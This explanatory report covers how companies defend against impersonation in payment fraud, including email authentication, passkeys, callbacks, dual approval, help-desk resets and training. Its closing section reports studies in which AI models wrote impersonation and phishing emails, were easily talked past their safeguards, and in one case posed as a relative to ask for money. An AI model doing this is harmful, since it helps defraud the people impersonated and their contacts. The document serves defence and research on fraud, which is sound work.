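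The company also uses its DMARC record to ask other servers to handle failures in one of three ways: do nothing, quarantine the message (usually in the spam folder), or reject it. The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, eds., 2026), lets the receiving server, in this case the firm's, ignore this request because some legitimate messages also fail. A forwarded email, for example, arrives from a machine that isn't on the SPF list.

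### How an impostor can pass

A thief who registers fabrikarn.com, with an "r" and an "n" in place of the "m", can publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it. A forged request sent from that domain passes all three checks because it comes from the domain it claims. A message from a free webmail account under the director's name passes too. Herr and Levine state that DMARC doesn't address similar-looking domains or false display names.

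A message from the director's compromised account passes DMARC because the company's own server sends and signs it. DMARC authenticates only the domain, so a pass doesn't show that the director was the person logged in.

DMARC is still worth having, because it forces an outsider to write from an address that is visibly wrong. But a careless DMARC record can undo this. Länge and colleagues point out that a company can tell servers to reject forgeries of fabrikam.com but leave its subdomains unprotected, which lets a thief write from an invented address at payments.fabrikam.com. Under the previous standard, a company could also apply its policy to only half of the failing messages, which a thief could get around by sending more of them.

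### How many domains enforce DMARC

Many domain owners publish a DMARC record but ask receivers to do nothing about messages that fail the check. The table combines Chenard's scan of 14 August 2026, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, with figures from Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026), the Internet Society and EasyDMARC (2026). "Enforce" means asking receivers to quarantine or reject failing messages, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

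| Domains, by popularity | Publish a DMARC record | Of those, enforce it | Share of all domains that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 (Palisade) | 72% | 83% | 60% |
| Top 100,000 (Chenard) | 58% | 64% | 37% |
| Top million (Internet Society) | 46% | 47% | 22% |
| Top 1.8 million (EasyDMARC) | 52% | 44% | 23% |

Palisade, which Chenard runs, and EasyDMARC both sell email security, but the records are public, so anyone can repeat these counts. The definitions vary a little. The Internet Society, for instance, counts a policy only if it applies to every failing message.

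Google and Yahoo began to require a DMARC record from large senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025, but all three accept a record that specifies no action against messages that fail the check. This is probably why so many domain owners went no further. Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 popular domains daily from April to December 2025, and the share with full rejection and reporting rose only from 13.1% to 14.8%.

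Offices do better than these averages suggest, since many popular websites hardly use email. After adjusting for popularity, Chenard found records on 89% of domains that receive mail through Microsoft 365, and 68% of the domains with records enforced them. About 61% of the Microsoft 365 domains therefore had enforced records.

A company can reject outside messages that falsely use its director's address without waiting for other organizations to act, because it controls both the record for its domain and the server that receives its employees' mail. It has no such control over the packaging supplier's domain. These counts don't measure how many frauds the policies prevented, and a thief whom DMARC stops can register a lookalike domain the same day.

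### Signing in without a secret to give away

Since DMARC passes mail from a hijacked account, the company also has to keep intruders out of its accounts. Passwords are weak protection because people can be tricked into typing them into a fake login page. A six-digit code from a phone has the same weakness because the fake page can pass the code to the real one before it expires.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current sign-in rules in July 2025, in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues. The chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines phishing resistance as the ability of a sign-in method to keep login secrets from a false site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person signing in). Passwords and typed codes do not meet this definition.

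Passkeys and security keys meet it. When the director registers one, a phone, laptop or small USB device creates a pair of keys for that website. The site gets the public key, and the private key stays with the director's device or with the service that copies passkeys between the director's devices. Each sign-in then works as follows:

1. The site sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
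2. The browser tells the device which web address it is actually connected to.
3. The device looks for a key that belongs to that address, and the director unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge together with the address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and address are the right ones.

If the finance employee believes an email in the director's exact style and follows its link to a false login page, that page can fetch a genuine challenge from the real site and pass it on. But the browser reports the false page's address, and the employee's device has no key for that address, so the thief can't log in even though the employee was deceived. Even if a faulty device did sign the challenge, the signature would contain the false page's address and the real site would reject it.

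NIST also recognises a stronger method, used by US government smart cards, that ties the signature to the particular encrypted connection. It works even against an attacker who has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real site's name.

A method can satisfy one security requirement and fail another. One-time codes resist replay, because an attacker can't reuse a code the director has already used, but they don't resist phishing, because an attacker who tricks the director into revealing a code may use it first. Some phone prompts only ask the user to press "approve". Attackers send so many of these that some people approve one to make them stop, and NIST no longer accepts this kind of prompt.

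NIST requires services at the middle of its three security levels to offer a phishing-resistant authentication option. Federal agencies must require their staff, contractors and partners to use one.

Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message had stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks against its users' accounts, but only 76% of targeted ones. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% and 90%, respectively. None of the users who signed in only with security keys fell victim. People who buy security keys are probably more careful than average, but the keys are also designed to resist phishing.

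### Ways around a passkey

After the director signs in, the site gives the browser a session secret, usually in a cookie, so that the director doesn't have to sign in again for every page. Malicious software on the director's laptop can copy the cookie, letting a thief open the mailbox from another computer without signing in. The false login pages that pass on passwords and codes also collect this cookie. TrendAI's case of the captured finance mailbox involved such an attack. A passkey blocks the false page but can't protect a cookie on an infected laptop. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen cookie is useful but require more frequent sign-ins.

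Many accounts also accept a weaker method for people who lose their device. If the director's account still accepts a password and a texted code, the false page can display a message that passkeys aren't working and ask for the password and code instead. The account is then about as safe as the texted code, which NIST classes as a restricted method because of the risks of the phone network. A help desk that resets logins over the phone can create a similar weakness.

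A thief may also persuade the director to connect an outside application to the mailbox, as in the campaign that used a fictitious State Department official. In a similar trick, the thief starts to sign in on their own computer, gets a short code meant for devices without a keyboard, and asks the director to enter it on the real login page. The director sees the correct address and signs in with a real passkey, which gives the thief's computer access. Administrators can prevent much of this by limiting which applications and devices staff may approve.

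Style matters again here, since a friendly request from a familiar colleague could be what persuades the director to enter the code.

### Email with a personal signature

DKIM signs a message on behalf of the whole company, regardless of who is logged in. With S/MIME, a standard that many office mail programs support, each person has their own key. The director's mail program signs the message, and the employee's checks the signature against a certificate that links the key to the director's address. OpenPGP does much the same without requiring a central authority to issue certificates.

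A digital signature is one of the few checks on a message that can expose an intruder in the sender's real account. If the director's private key is on a smart card in her pocket, a thief with a stolen web session can send messages as the director but can't sign them. The check fails if the mail provider holds the key and signs automatically, because the thief's messages then get valid signatures too.

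The signature also covers attachments, so the thief can't resend last March's request with a new attachment. An exact copy of the old email would still pass the signature check. Someone using the lookalike domain fabrikarn.com can also get a valid certificate for an address there, so the employee has to check whose signature it is.

Few people sign their email, because signing takes much more work than DKIM, which a company sets up once for everybody. With S/MIME, each employee needs a certificate that has to be renewed and a copy of the key on every device they write from. Recipients need a program that checks signatures and a way to get the right public keys. DMARC's designers considered S/MIME but left it out, partly because distributing those keys was difficult. Mailing lists and security filters that add a line to a message also break its signature, so employees see warnings about genuine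 mail.

Early adopters of email signing gain little. A missing signature is suspicious only if the director always signs, and an employee who receives mostly unsigned mail won't notice another unsigned message. Signing is more practical inside one organisation, which can issue keys to all its staff and have its server flag any unsigned payment request.

### Names in workplace chat

In a workplace chat system such as Microsoft Teams, the company's directory normally supplies the name beside each internal message. An outsider can't message the finance employee from the director's internal account just by typing the director's name, so the name is about as reliable as the director's sign-in.

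Outsiders can still contact employees through Teams, which by default lets users at other organisations find, message and call them if both sides allow it. In *Attackers Exploit Teams External Chat to Breach Organizations in Under 15 Minutes*, Coker (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Arctic Wolf described more than 400 incidents in which attackers used this feature. In many of them, the attacker flooded an employee's inbox with hundreds of newsletter confirmations, then posed as IT support on Teams and offered to fix the problem. The next step was usually to get remote control of the employee's computer.

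The attackers used invented names such as "IT Service Desk – Liam", so they had no real colleague's style to imitate.

The 400 incidents can't be converted to a rate without the number of organisations and chats they came from. Redmond (2026), in *Federated Chat Attack Hyped by IT Security Company Report*, was sceptical of a security company's report that 30% of the organisations it monitored had encountered a fake IT worker in Teams. In a later article, *Teams Protects Against Impersonation* (2026), Redmond noted that companies can already defend themselves, for example by listing the outside organisations that may contact their staff, which Arctic Wolf also recommends. Such a list doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over an account at an approved supplier.

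Microsoft has added several protections against outsiders:

- Since December 2025, Teams has warned users when a new outside contact's domain resembles their own company's. Microsoft (2025) used fabrikarn.com as its example. The user can still accept the chat after a second prompt.
- From September 2026, Teams restricts outside contact by organisations that have only the default address Microsoft gives them, as Redmond (2026) reported in *MOERA-Only Tenants To Face Restricted Federated Chat*. Attackers used such addresses in 30% to 40% of Arctic Wolf's cases, since they take minutes to set up and need no verification.
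- In October 2026 Microsoft announced an AI system, due in November, that reads the context of a conversation to detect phishing, mainly in first chats with outsiders. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft Teams is getting a suite new AI features*, reports that users may see a warning when it finds something suspicious.
- The October announcements also covered meetings. Microsoft gave notice of impersonation protection on 29 October, and Hale (2026), in *Microsoft Teams will soon be able to spot third-party deepfakes*, reported that deepfake detection was on its way.

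The domain warning leaves the final decision to the employee, and Microsoft tells users who see a warning to check the sender's name and address. The chat protections mostly cover first contact from outside, so they would not help with a message from the director's captured account, which would arrive in a conversation that may go back years. They also have no effect on WhatsApp or a personal phone.

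### Noticing that an account has changed hands

An intruder who has signed in may still behave differently from the account's owner. Security software looks for a login from a new device or country, two logins from places too far apart to travel between in the time, or a new rule that deletes incoming replies. It can also examine what the account sends and to whom.

Ho and colleagues' detector for lateral phishing has some of the best published results. Their dataset contained 113 million emails from employees of 92 organisations. The detector caught 87% of the known attacks in the test data and raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails, and 23% of its alerts were correct.

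At a company with 10,000 internal messages a day, that rate would produce about one false alarm a month, compared with about 1,100 a day for the style check in the earlier example. Three out of four alerts from Ho and colleagues' detector were still wrong because real attacks were very rare, but a security team can easily investigate so few alerts.

The 87% is probably too high, since the researchers could count only attacks that they found themselves or that employees reported. The bank-details request would probably pass, because it has no link and goes to one person who hears from the director every week. An intruder can also avoid login alerts by connecting through a computer in the director's city during office hours.

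Unlike a sign-in check, this kind of monitoring often works only after the intruder has started to act. It is much more useful against an attacker who writes to hundreds of people than against one who only reads messages for weeks before sending a single email.

### Control of an account, whatever the words

The table lists each check against the positions from which an attacker can write. Imitating a voice or face doesn't affect any of the checks, so the last column covers both kinds of account takeover.

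| Check | What a pass establishes | Lookalike sender | Unmanaged channel | Account takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMARC | The domain's owner authorised its use | Stops exact forgeries only | No effect | No effect |
| Passkey or security key | Someone unlocked a registered device | No effect | No effect | Prevents most phishing of logins, but not stolen sessions |
| Personal signature | Someone used the key for that address | Helps if staff check the address | No effect | Helps if the intruder can't reach the key |
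| Internal chat name | The message came from that account | Marks the sender as an outsider | No effect | No effect |
| Behavioural detection | Nothing unusual has happened | Little effect | No effect | Catches some intruders |

These checks establish control of a domain, an account or a device, and the writing style of a message does not affect the result. A request that the director sends from the usual laptop passes every check, even if an AI assistant wrote it in stiff, generic prose. A flawless imitation of the director's style fails the first check if it comes from a forged fabrikam.com address.

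## Callbacks, second approvals, shared secrets and training

The finance employee can't learn from the technical checks whether an intruder is using the director's session or whether the packaging supplier has a new bank account. The employee can ask the director and the supplier, provided the questions reach them and not the thief. An out-of-band check confirms a request over a second channel that the requester did not supply. In offices this is usually a phone call, known as a callback.

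### The bank-details request, checked by phone

The employee has two facts to confirm, because the director may have sent the request in good faith after reading a forged letter. A careful check runs as follows:

1. The employee leaves the email alone. A reply is useless if an intruder controls the mailbox, and any phone number in the message or its attachment may be the thief's.
2. The employee looks up the director's number in the company directory, and the supplier's number in the record the company made when it first took the supplier on.
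3. The employee calls the director, repeats the request and asks whether the director made it.
4. The employee calls the supplier and has somebody in its accounts department read out the new account number. If the employee read it out instead, the other person could too easily say yes without looking.
5. The employee writes down the time, the number dialled, where that number came from, who answered and what they said.

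A callback's security comes from who controls the phone number. A thief with access to the director's mailbox can answer the director's email but not the phone, so the employee doesn't have to recognise the director's voice.

For the same reason, an incoming call proves much less than an outgoing one, even if the right number appears on the screen. *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026), a collection of cases from the US Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), describes a fraudster who posed as a company's banking partner and used the bank's real phone number. The company discovered the fraud by contacting the bank directly.

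Sometimes the second channel can be asking the supposed sender in person. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026), a banker tells of someone who was sitting next to the boss in a meeting when they received an urgent email that sounded like the boss and asked for an immediate payment.

### How a callback fails

The most common callback mistake is probably to call the number in the message. One company in AFP's annual fraud survey (2026) received new bank details from someone posing as a client, and its accounts staff called the number in the email to confirm them. The company avoided a loss by luck. Its system failed to update the details, so the payment went to the real client. The fraudster then demanded the money again and the company wired it, but the wire was returned because the fraudulent account couldn't accept wires. The staff spoke to the actual client only after that.

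Other companies confirmed the request by email, sometimes in the same thread. Messaging the director on Teams has a similar weakness if the intruder's stolen session also gives access to Teams.

A thief can also take over the director's real number and receive the employee's call. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that agencies in four countries last updated in July 2025, describes a criminal group that persuaded phone companies to move victims' numbers to its own SIM cards. Calling the supplier as well makes the fraud harder, because the thief would have to take over a second number. If staff can edit their own directory entries, an intruder in the director's account could also replace the number before sending the request.

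Most thieves will find it easier to talk the employee out of calling than to defeat the callback itself. A thief posing as the director might claim to be about to board a plane, or say that the deal is secret or that the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries. A callback rule therefore has to apply to every change of bank details, and even the director must not be able to waive it. This also makes the call less awkward, because a routine call doesn't suggest that the employee suspects anyone.

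### How often people make the call

AFP surveyed 465 corporate treasury staff in January 2026 about their defences against business email compromise. The table gives the share whose organisation has each practice and the share who rate it "very effective".

| Practice | Have it | Rate it very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96% | 58% |
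| Training staff to spot fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |
| Calling the payee on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior sign-off for payments above a threshold | 94% | 52% |
| Ban on starting payments from emails or similar messages | 91% | 53% |
| Passcodes known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |

Callbacks received the highest rating of all the practices in the survey, but the ratings are the opinions of people who run the defences. Staff may not follow a company's callback rule, and AFP describes several incidents in which they skipped the call. AFP doesn't report what share of payment changes staff check by phone or how many frauds the calls stopped.

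A callback rule works only when staff follow it. Suppose a properly made call exposes 95% of false requests, but staff make the call for only 70% of them. The company then stops about 67% of false requests. Staff would also tend to call less often about false requests than genuine ones, because thieves try to discourage the call.

The case for callbacks therefore rests on reasoning, official advice such as the FBI's, and individual frauds that a call did or would have stopped. The reasoning is good because a call tests something the sender can't change by writing better. A company can also cheaply measure how often its finance staff check requests by sending them a few fake requests to change bank details and counting how many they check.

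### What a familiar voice proves

Many people would feel safer once they heard the director speak. That feeling is weak evidence if the other person chose the channel.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), researchers used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings of each. They then played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said yes for all pairs of genuine recordings of one person, 83% of pairs in which one clip was a clone, and 11% of pairs by different people with similar voices.

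Recognising a caller's voice is good evidence that the caller is not an ordinary impostor, since listeners were about nine times as likely to say "same person" when it was true as when it was false. For a cloned voice, the ratio is only about 1.2. If one call in 100 used a cloned voice, hearing what sounded like the right person would lower the probability of fraud from 1% to about 0.8%.

Another 300 people listened for signs of AI instead, and correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. By the same arithmetic, judging a voice to be artificial would raise the probability of fraud from 1% to just under 2%. Listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so clones may be easier to detect in a real conversation.

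Other results vary widely. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many earlier studies found accuracy between 60% and 80%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people heard the first 10 to 15 seconds of scam calls and did worse than guessing, though the sample was small and the voices were synthetic rather than cloned from real people. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments with cloned voices in which speakers' accents biased listeners' judgments of identity.

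Barrington and colleagues' listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas the finance employee knows the director. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the voice very well, such as a partner or close friend. However, the review of earlier studies describes an experiment in which participants judged the cloned voice of a professor they knew correctly only 37% of the time. A director whom the employee hears once a month is probably more like the professor than the partner.

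Training may not help much either. One study in the same review found that training improved detection, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their answers.

The evidence on video is more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite some studies in which people did only slightly better than chance at spotting fake videos of someone talking, and a large one in which people were consistently at least 80% accurate with political speeches. But politicians are unusually familiar, and these were recordings rather than live calls. In the Arup theft, a live call with several fake colleagues persuaded an employee who had been suspicious.

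Such calls still seem to be a small part of payment fraud. In AFP's survey, 7% of respondents whose organisations had experienced actual or attempted payment fraud named a deepfake attempt as a source.

### A second approver and a waiting period

A company can also assume that someone will eventually mistake an impostor for the director, and arrange its payments so that one mistake isn't enough to lose the money. With dual approval, one employee enters the new bank details and another must approve them before the system uses them.

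The benefit of a second approval depends on whether the two people check separately. Suppose each would miss a false request 20% of the time. If they check independently, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second person checks properly only half the time and otherwise relies on the first person, both miss it 12% of the time. If the second person always clicks "approve" because a careful colleague has already looked, the request gets through 20% of the time, the same as with one approver.

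Two conscientious people can also make the same mistake if they look at the same evidence. In one of AFP's cases, a scammer took over an important supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which went through "in the normal way with all approval steps". Every approver presumably saw a plausible invoice from the supplier's real address. A second approver should therefore look up the supplier's number and make a separate call, or at least check the record to see which number the first person dialled and where that number came from.

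The system also has to enforce the arrangement, so that one login can't both enter and approve a change. The director can't be the second approver of a request in the director's own name, because an intruder in that account could then approve it. The rule should cover any change to a supplier's account details. Senior sign-off often applies only to payments above a threshold, so a thief can ask for less. A false account number in the supplier's record also diverts every later invoice, large or small.

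A waiting period also protects the payment. The company might hold new bank details for two working days and tell both the director and the supplier's existing contact about the change. Anyone who knows the request is false then has time to object before the money leaves. In AFP's case of the captured supplier mailbox, the scammer also asked for a change of bank details, and staff entered it before the treasury department could confirm it. A compulsory delay would have given the department time to check.

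Waiting doesn't help by itself, since an intruder who has watched a mailbox for weeks can wait two more days. The notice has to reach people through a channel where the intruder can't read and delete it, such as a text message or a letter. A delay also causes problems when the supplier really has closed its old account, so some companies will want a faster route for urgent payments. That route needs a callback at least as strict, because thieves will also claim that their payments are urgent.

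AFP advises companies to set standard payment times and examine emergency payments closely. It doesn't measure how much delays or second approvals reduce fraud, so the argument for them again rests mainly on reasoning. The recovery figures strengthen that argument. Of the organisations that experienced payment fraud in 2025, 30% recovered more than three quarters of the lost money and 20% recovered none. One organisation sent three payments totalling $150,000 to a false supplier account and recovered $915.

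### Code phrases and the Ferrari call

An employee who is already on the phone with someone can try to check who it is by asking for something only the real person knows. The best-known example is from July 2024, when a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Lepido's *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (2024) reported that the messages came from an unfamiliar number with a different profile picture.

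The executive then received a call from someone convincingly imitating Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential, and wanted help with a currency-hedge transaction. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The question worked partly because the executive made it up on the spot, so the impostor couldn't prepare. The impostor also seems to have had no access to Vigna's correspondence. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, someone with access to his mailbox could have found the title in seconds by searching for "book", or had a language model search during the call. A compromised mailbox holds the answers to many questions that feel private, such as where two colleagues had lunch, what a client complained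 about or when somebody's daughter was ill.

A good question is therefore about something the two people have only discussed aloud. The real director may still have forgotten it, and an impostor can claim to have forgotten it too. The Ferrari executive could have avoided this problem by hanging up and calling Vigna's usual number.

Colleagues can agree on a code phrase in advance, which removes the problem of patchy memory. They should do it in person, because intruders read internal messages and could find a phrase sent by email. The FBI found that Scattered Spider often searched a victim's Slack, Teams and email for discussion of the intrusion, and joined the calls where staff were planning their response.

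A phrase can also leak when it is used. A thief could call the director, pose as the finance employee and ask for the phrase, then call the employee and repeat it. A passkey resists this relay because its signature works only for the real site's address, whereas anyone who hears a spoken phrase can repeat it. Changing the phrase after each use stops a thief from reusing an old one, but the thief could still relay a new one immediately.

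Secrets also become hard to manage as a group grows. If every pair in a team of 50 had its own phrase, the team would need 1,225 of them (50 × 49 ÷ 2). If all 50 shared one, a single careless person could give it away. Code phrases therefore suit small groups whose members often arrange large payments with one another. No trial seems to have measured how often code phrases stop an impostor, and the Ferrari case is a single success described by anonymous sources.

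### The help desk as a way around a strong login

Staff lose phones and forget passwords, so every company needs a way to restore their access. A thief who persuades the IT help desk to reset the director's login doesn't have to defeat the director's passkey, because the help desk will register the thief's device.

Two British retailers suffered such impersonation in April 2025. Carrier Management (2025) relayed a report by the website BleepingComputer that the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op both began with calls to IT help desks, which reset the passwords of the employees the callers claimed to be. The Marks & Spencer chairman, Archie Norman, told Parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attack on his company involved "sophisticated impersonation" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said the attackers "appeared as an individual, with their details", and got in partly through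 an outside company. They entered on 17 April, and Marks & Spencer noticed on the 19th. It estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

Rob Elsey, the Co-op's head of digital technology, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers had impersonated a colleague and correctly answered several security questions. They began to misuse the account about an hour after the reset, and the Co-op's systems detected this within minutes. The attackers still copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth, but the company stopped them from deploying ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

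This is the weakness of questions about personal facts, on a much larger scale than at Ferrari. A help-desk worker who has never met the employee can only ask about facts on file, most of which other people can find out. According to the FBI's advisory, Scattered Spider collected personal details from social media, leaked databases and commercial services. It also called several times before attempting a reset, first to learn what the help desk would ask and then to gather the answers.

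Official guidance followed quickly, but much of it is general. *Incidents impacting retailers*, which Ellison and Whitehouse wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in May 2025, advised organisations to review how help desks authenticate staff before resetting passwords, especially for staff with extensive access, but didn't prescribe a method. It also recommended monitoring for risky logins, which could catch an intruder after a mistaken reset. In the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks*, the security specialist Lisa Forte mentioned code words such as "BluePenguin" as one idea under discussion.

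Help desks could follow a stricter procedure based on the same reasoning as callbacks. The help desk would end the call and dial the number that the personnel department has on file, or ask the employee's manager to confirm the request face to face or on a known number. It could require directors and system administrators to visit in person with an identity card. It could also notify the account's existing devices and delay access to payments for a day. A spare security key, registered in advance and kept in a safe, would make many resets unnecessary. These measures slow down honest people who are locked out, often when they most need access, and there is little data on how many fraudulent resets each would prevent.

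### What training changes

Nearly all of AFP's respondents train their staff to spot fraudulent emails. The best trials find that this makes only a small difference.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, over eight months in 2023 for *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). The hospital had randomly assigned the employees to five groups of about 3,950, and each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. The training was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or specific to the email. Anyone in the control group who clicked the link saw an error message.

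Across the ten emails, the click rate averaged 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. In a finance team of five, that would reduce the chance of at least one click from about 52% to 47%. The choice of email mattered far more, since under 2% clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 31% on one about holiday policy.

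The hospital also required general security training every year. Employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had done it many months earlier.

Most visits to the training pages were brief, which may explain much of the result. Over half lasted no more than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than others in the same groups. The exercise may have taught them something, or more careful people may have been more likely to finish it. Static pages showed no such benefit, and people who completed several of them clicked more often.

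*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an earlier trial at a large company, where voluntary training was harmful overall. Among people who received the training, 801 clicked on two or more simulated phishing emails, compared with 647 among those who did not. The company did not test compulsory training.

Many other studies report larger benefits. Ho, Mirian and colleagues note that most of these took place in laboratories and often measured quiz scores. In one laboratory experiment, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material. Some workplace studies found that click rates fell over time but had no untrained group for comparison, so the later emails may just have been less tempting. A study of 7,089 Korean organisations linked more training time to fewer security incidents, but organisations that spend more on training may also have better technical defences. The laboratory results suggest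 that people can learn if they pay attention, but the trials in workplaces suggest that they usually don't pay attention.

Punishing employees who fail phishing tests looks even less promising. In AFP's survey, 35% of organisations dismiss employees who repeatedly fail simulated tests or open phishing emails. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of staff clicked at least once in eight months and nearly 10% clicked at least three times. A company with similar results that fired people after a third click would lose nearly a tenth of its staff in that time. Those who remained might be slower to report a mistake, leaving the bank less time to recall the money.

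Reminders may work as well as training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe a later, smaller trial in which trained staff did no better than staff who only received emails warning of consequences for future failures. All these workplace trials measured clicks, and none tested whether training makes a finance employee more likely to call a supplier about new bank details. Making that call should be easier to teach than spotting a false email, because the employee only has to know that a change of bank details always requires one.

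## What model developers can do about imitation of real people

Somebody who pastes the director's emails into a chatbot and asks it to write a request for bank details in the same style may be a thief, the director saving time, an assistant with permission, or a security trainer preparing a mock attack. The model would write much the same message for all of them, and it usually cannot verify who is asking or whether the director agreed.

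A memo that parodies a famous chief executive's style imitates someone who never agreed to it, but it deceives nobody if readers can see that it is a joke. A rule requiring consent would forbid the memo, while a rule against deceit would allow it but leave the developer to guess what each user intends.

### What the usage policies forbid

The large developers all forbid using their models to imitate someone's writing for fraud, on slightly different grounds. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but don't define impersonation. A separate rule covers the use of someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. It gives photorealistic images and voices as examples but doesn't specify whether writing style counts as likeness.

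Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits impersonating real people to falsely attribute content to them or to mislead an audience about its origin. The company's guidance for AI agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, also prohibits agents from impersonating private or public individuals without their consent. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits impersonating people "living or dead" when the user intends to deceive and doesn't disclose the impersonation.

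Meta has released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* for one of them, Llama 3, prohibits impersonating people without permission. The Llama 4 policy has the same clause, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences.

| Developer | What makes an imitation a breach | Where consent matters | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
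| OpenAI | Impersonation, undefined | Use of a person's likeness | Case-by-case approval for partners |
| Anthropic | False attribution, or misleading people about the origin | Rules for agents | Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction |
| Google | Undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Not part of the impersonation rule | Possible on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or for public benefit |
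| Meta (Llama 3) | No consent, authorisation or legal right | The main test | None listed, though "legal right" may cover parody |

Some of these rules fit ghostwriting badly. A speechwriter has the speaker's consent, which satisfies Meta's impersonation clause, but the audience may well believe the speaker wrote every word. On a strict reading of Anthropic's rule, that misleads people about the origin of the speech. Meta's policy also prohibits representing Llama 3's output as human-generated. Taken literally, this could apply to a director who signs an email drafted by the model without saying so. The developers presumably don't mean to ban either practice, since drafting is one of the main uses of these models.

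The wording of a developer's acceptable use policy matters even though a thief will ignore it, because developers train their models to refuse what their policies prohibit, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes. If the policy is vague about ghostwriting, the people who train the model have to decide for themselves which requests it should refuse.

### How models responded to deceptive requests

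The published tests used models from 2024, which refused few requests. Iofinova and colleagues gave each of five models four requests that an impostor might make: an angry resignation, a confession of stealing from a friend, a letter asking parents to promote an online shop, and a plea to a friend for an urgent $200 loan through an obscure payment site. Sixteen of the 20 attempts succeeded at once, and ChatGPT wrote the resignation after asking the user to confirm.

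Only Claude 3.5 Haiku showed much resistance. It did not write the resignation or the confession. It identified the loan request as phishing and removed the suspicious link, but still wrote the email, asking for a bank transfer.

This is a poor measure of how well the safeguards worked, because none of the four requests shows that the user is posing as somebody else. People do resign in anger, confess to thefts and lose their wallets abroad. If the user was honest, Claude should have written the resignation, as the other models did.

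Shi and colleagues also used their imitations in a test closer to real fraud. Many models refused when asked directly to deceive someone for money, but all of them eventually took part in such a scenario. In one published exchange, Claude posed as a particular person, told "mom" about a car accident and asked for help with more than $2,000 of medical bills. They report this as an observation, not a measured refusal rate.

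Heiding and colleagues also got around the safeguards easily when they had models write phishing emails, and the models never refused to research the targets. Heiding and colleagues suggest that safeguards work less well when a model acts as an agent with tools such as a web browser. Each step in researching a target, like looking up where someone works, is harmless by itself.

Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results don't show how often current ones refuse. Better training should help models refuse requests that plainly describe a fraud, but it can't do much about requests that contain no sign of one.

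### Refusing signs of deceit

Training a model to refuse all imitation of real people's writing would deprive honest users of a useful feature and do little to stop fraudsters, since Bethany and colleagues' supervisor email drew many clicks without imitating anyone's style. It makes more sense for the model to look for signs of deceit. A user might claim to be the director but ask who approves the director's payments, or ask for a reason why finance must not phone to check. Someone who requests a lookalike domain along with the email also reveals an intent to deceive.

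Models can recognise many phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, and it classified about 97% correctly without flagging any genuine ones. The models they tested did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked its purpose. A developer could use a second model to judge whether each draft is suspicious before the user sees it. This check might well miss the bank-details request, which looks like thousands of genuine ones.

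Because fraud is rare, even an accurate check would stop more honest users than fraudsters. Style checks on office mail have the same problem. If one in 10,000 requests is fraudulent, a check that catches 90% of fraudulent requests and wrongly stops 1% of honest ones would stop about 110 honest requests for every fraudulent one it caught.

Instead of refusing, the model could write the message but leave out the new account number, or remind the user that finance should confirm the change by phone. This delays an honest director by only a few seconds. A thief can type in the number by hand, so these measures help mainly when the thief is sending many messages automatically.

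### Limiting style features to the owner's writing

Gmail's drafting feature learns from the signed-in user's own emails. Developers of such features could require this, so that nobody can select a colleague's style and the software ignores other people's text in quoted threads. This would stop a lookalike sender from using the company's own software to imitate the director.

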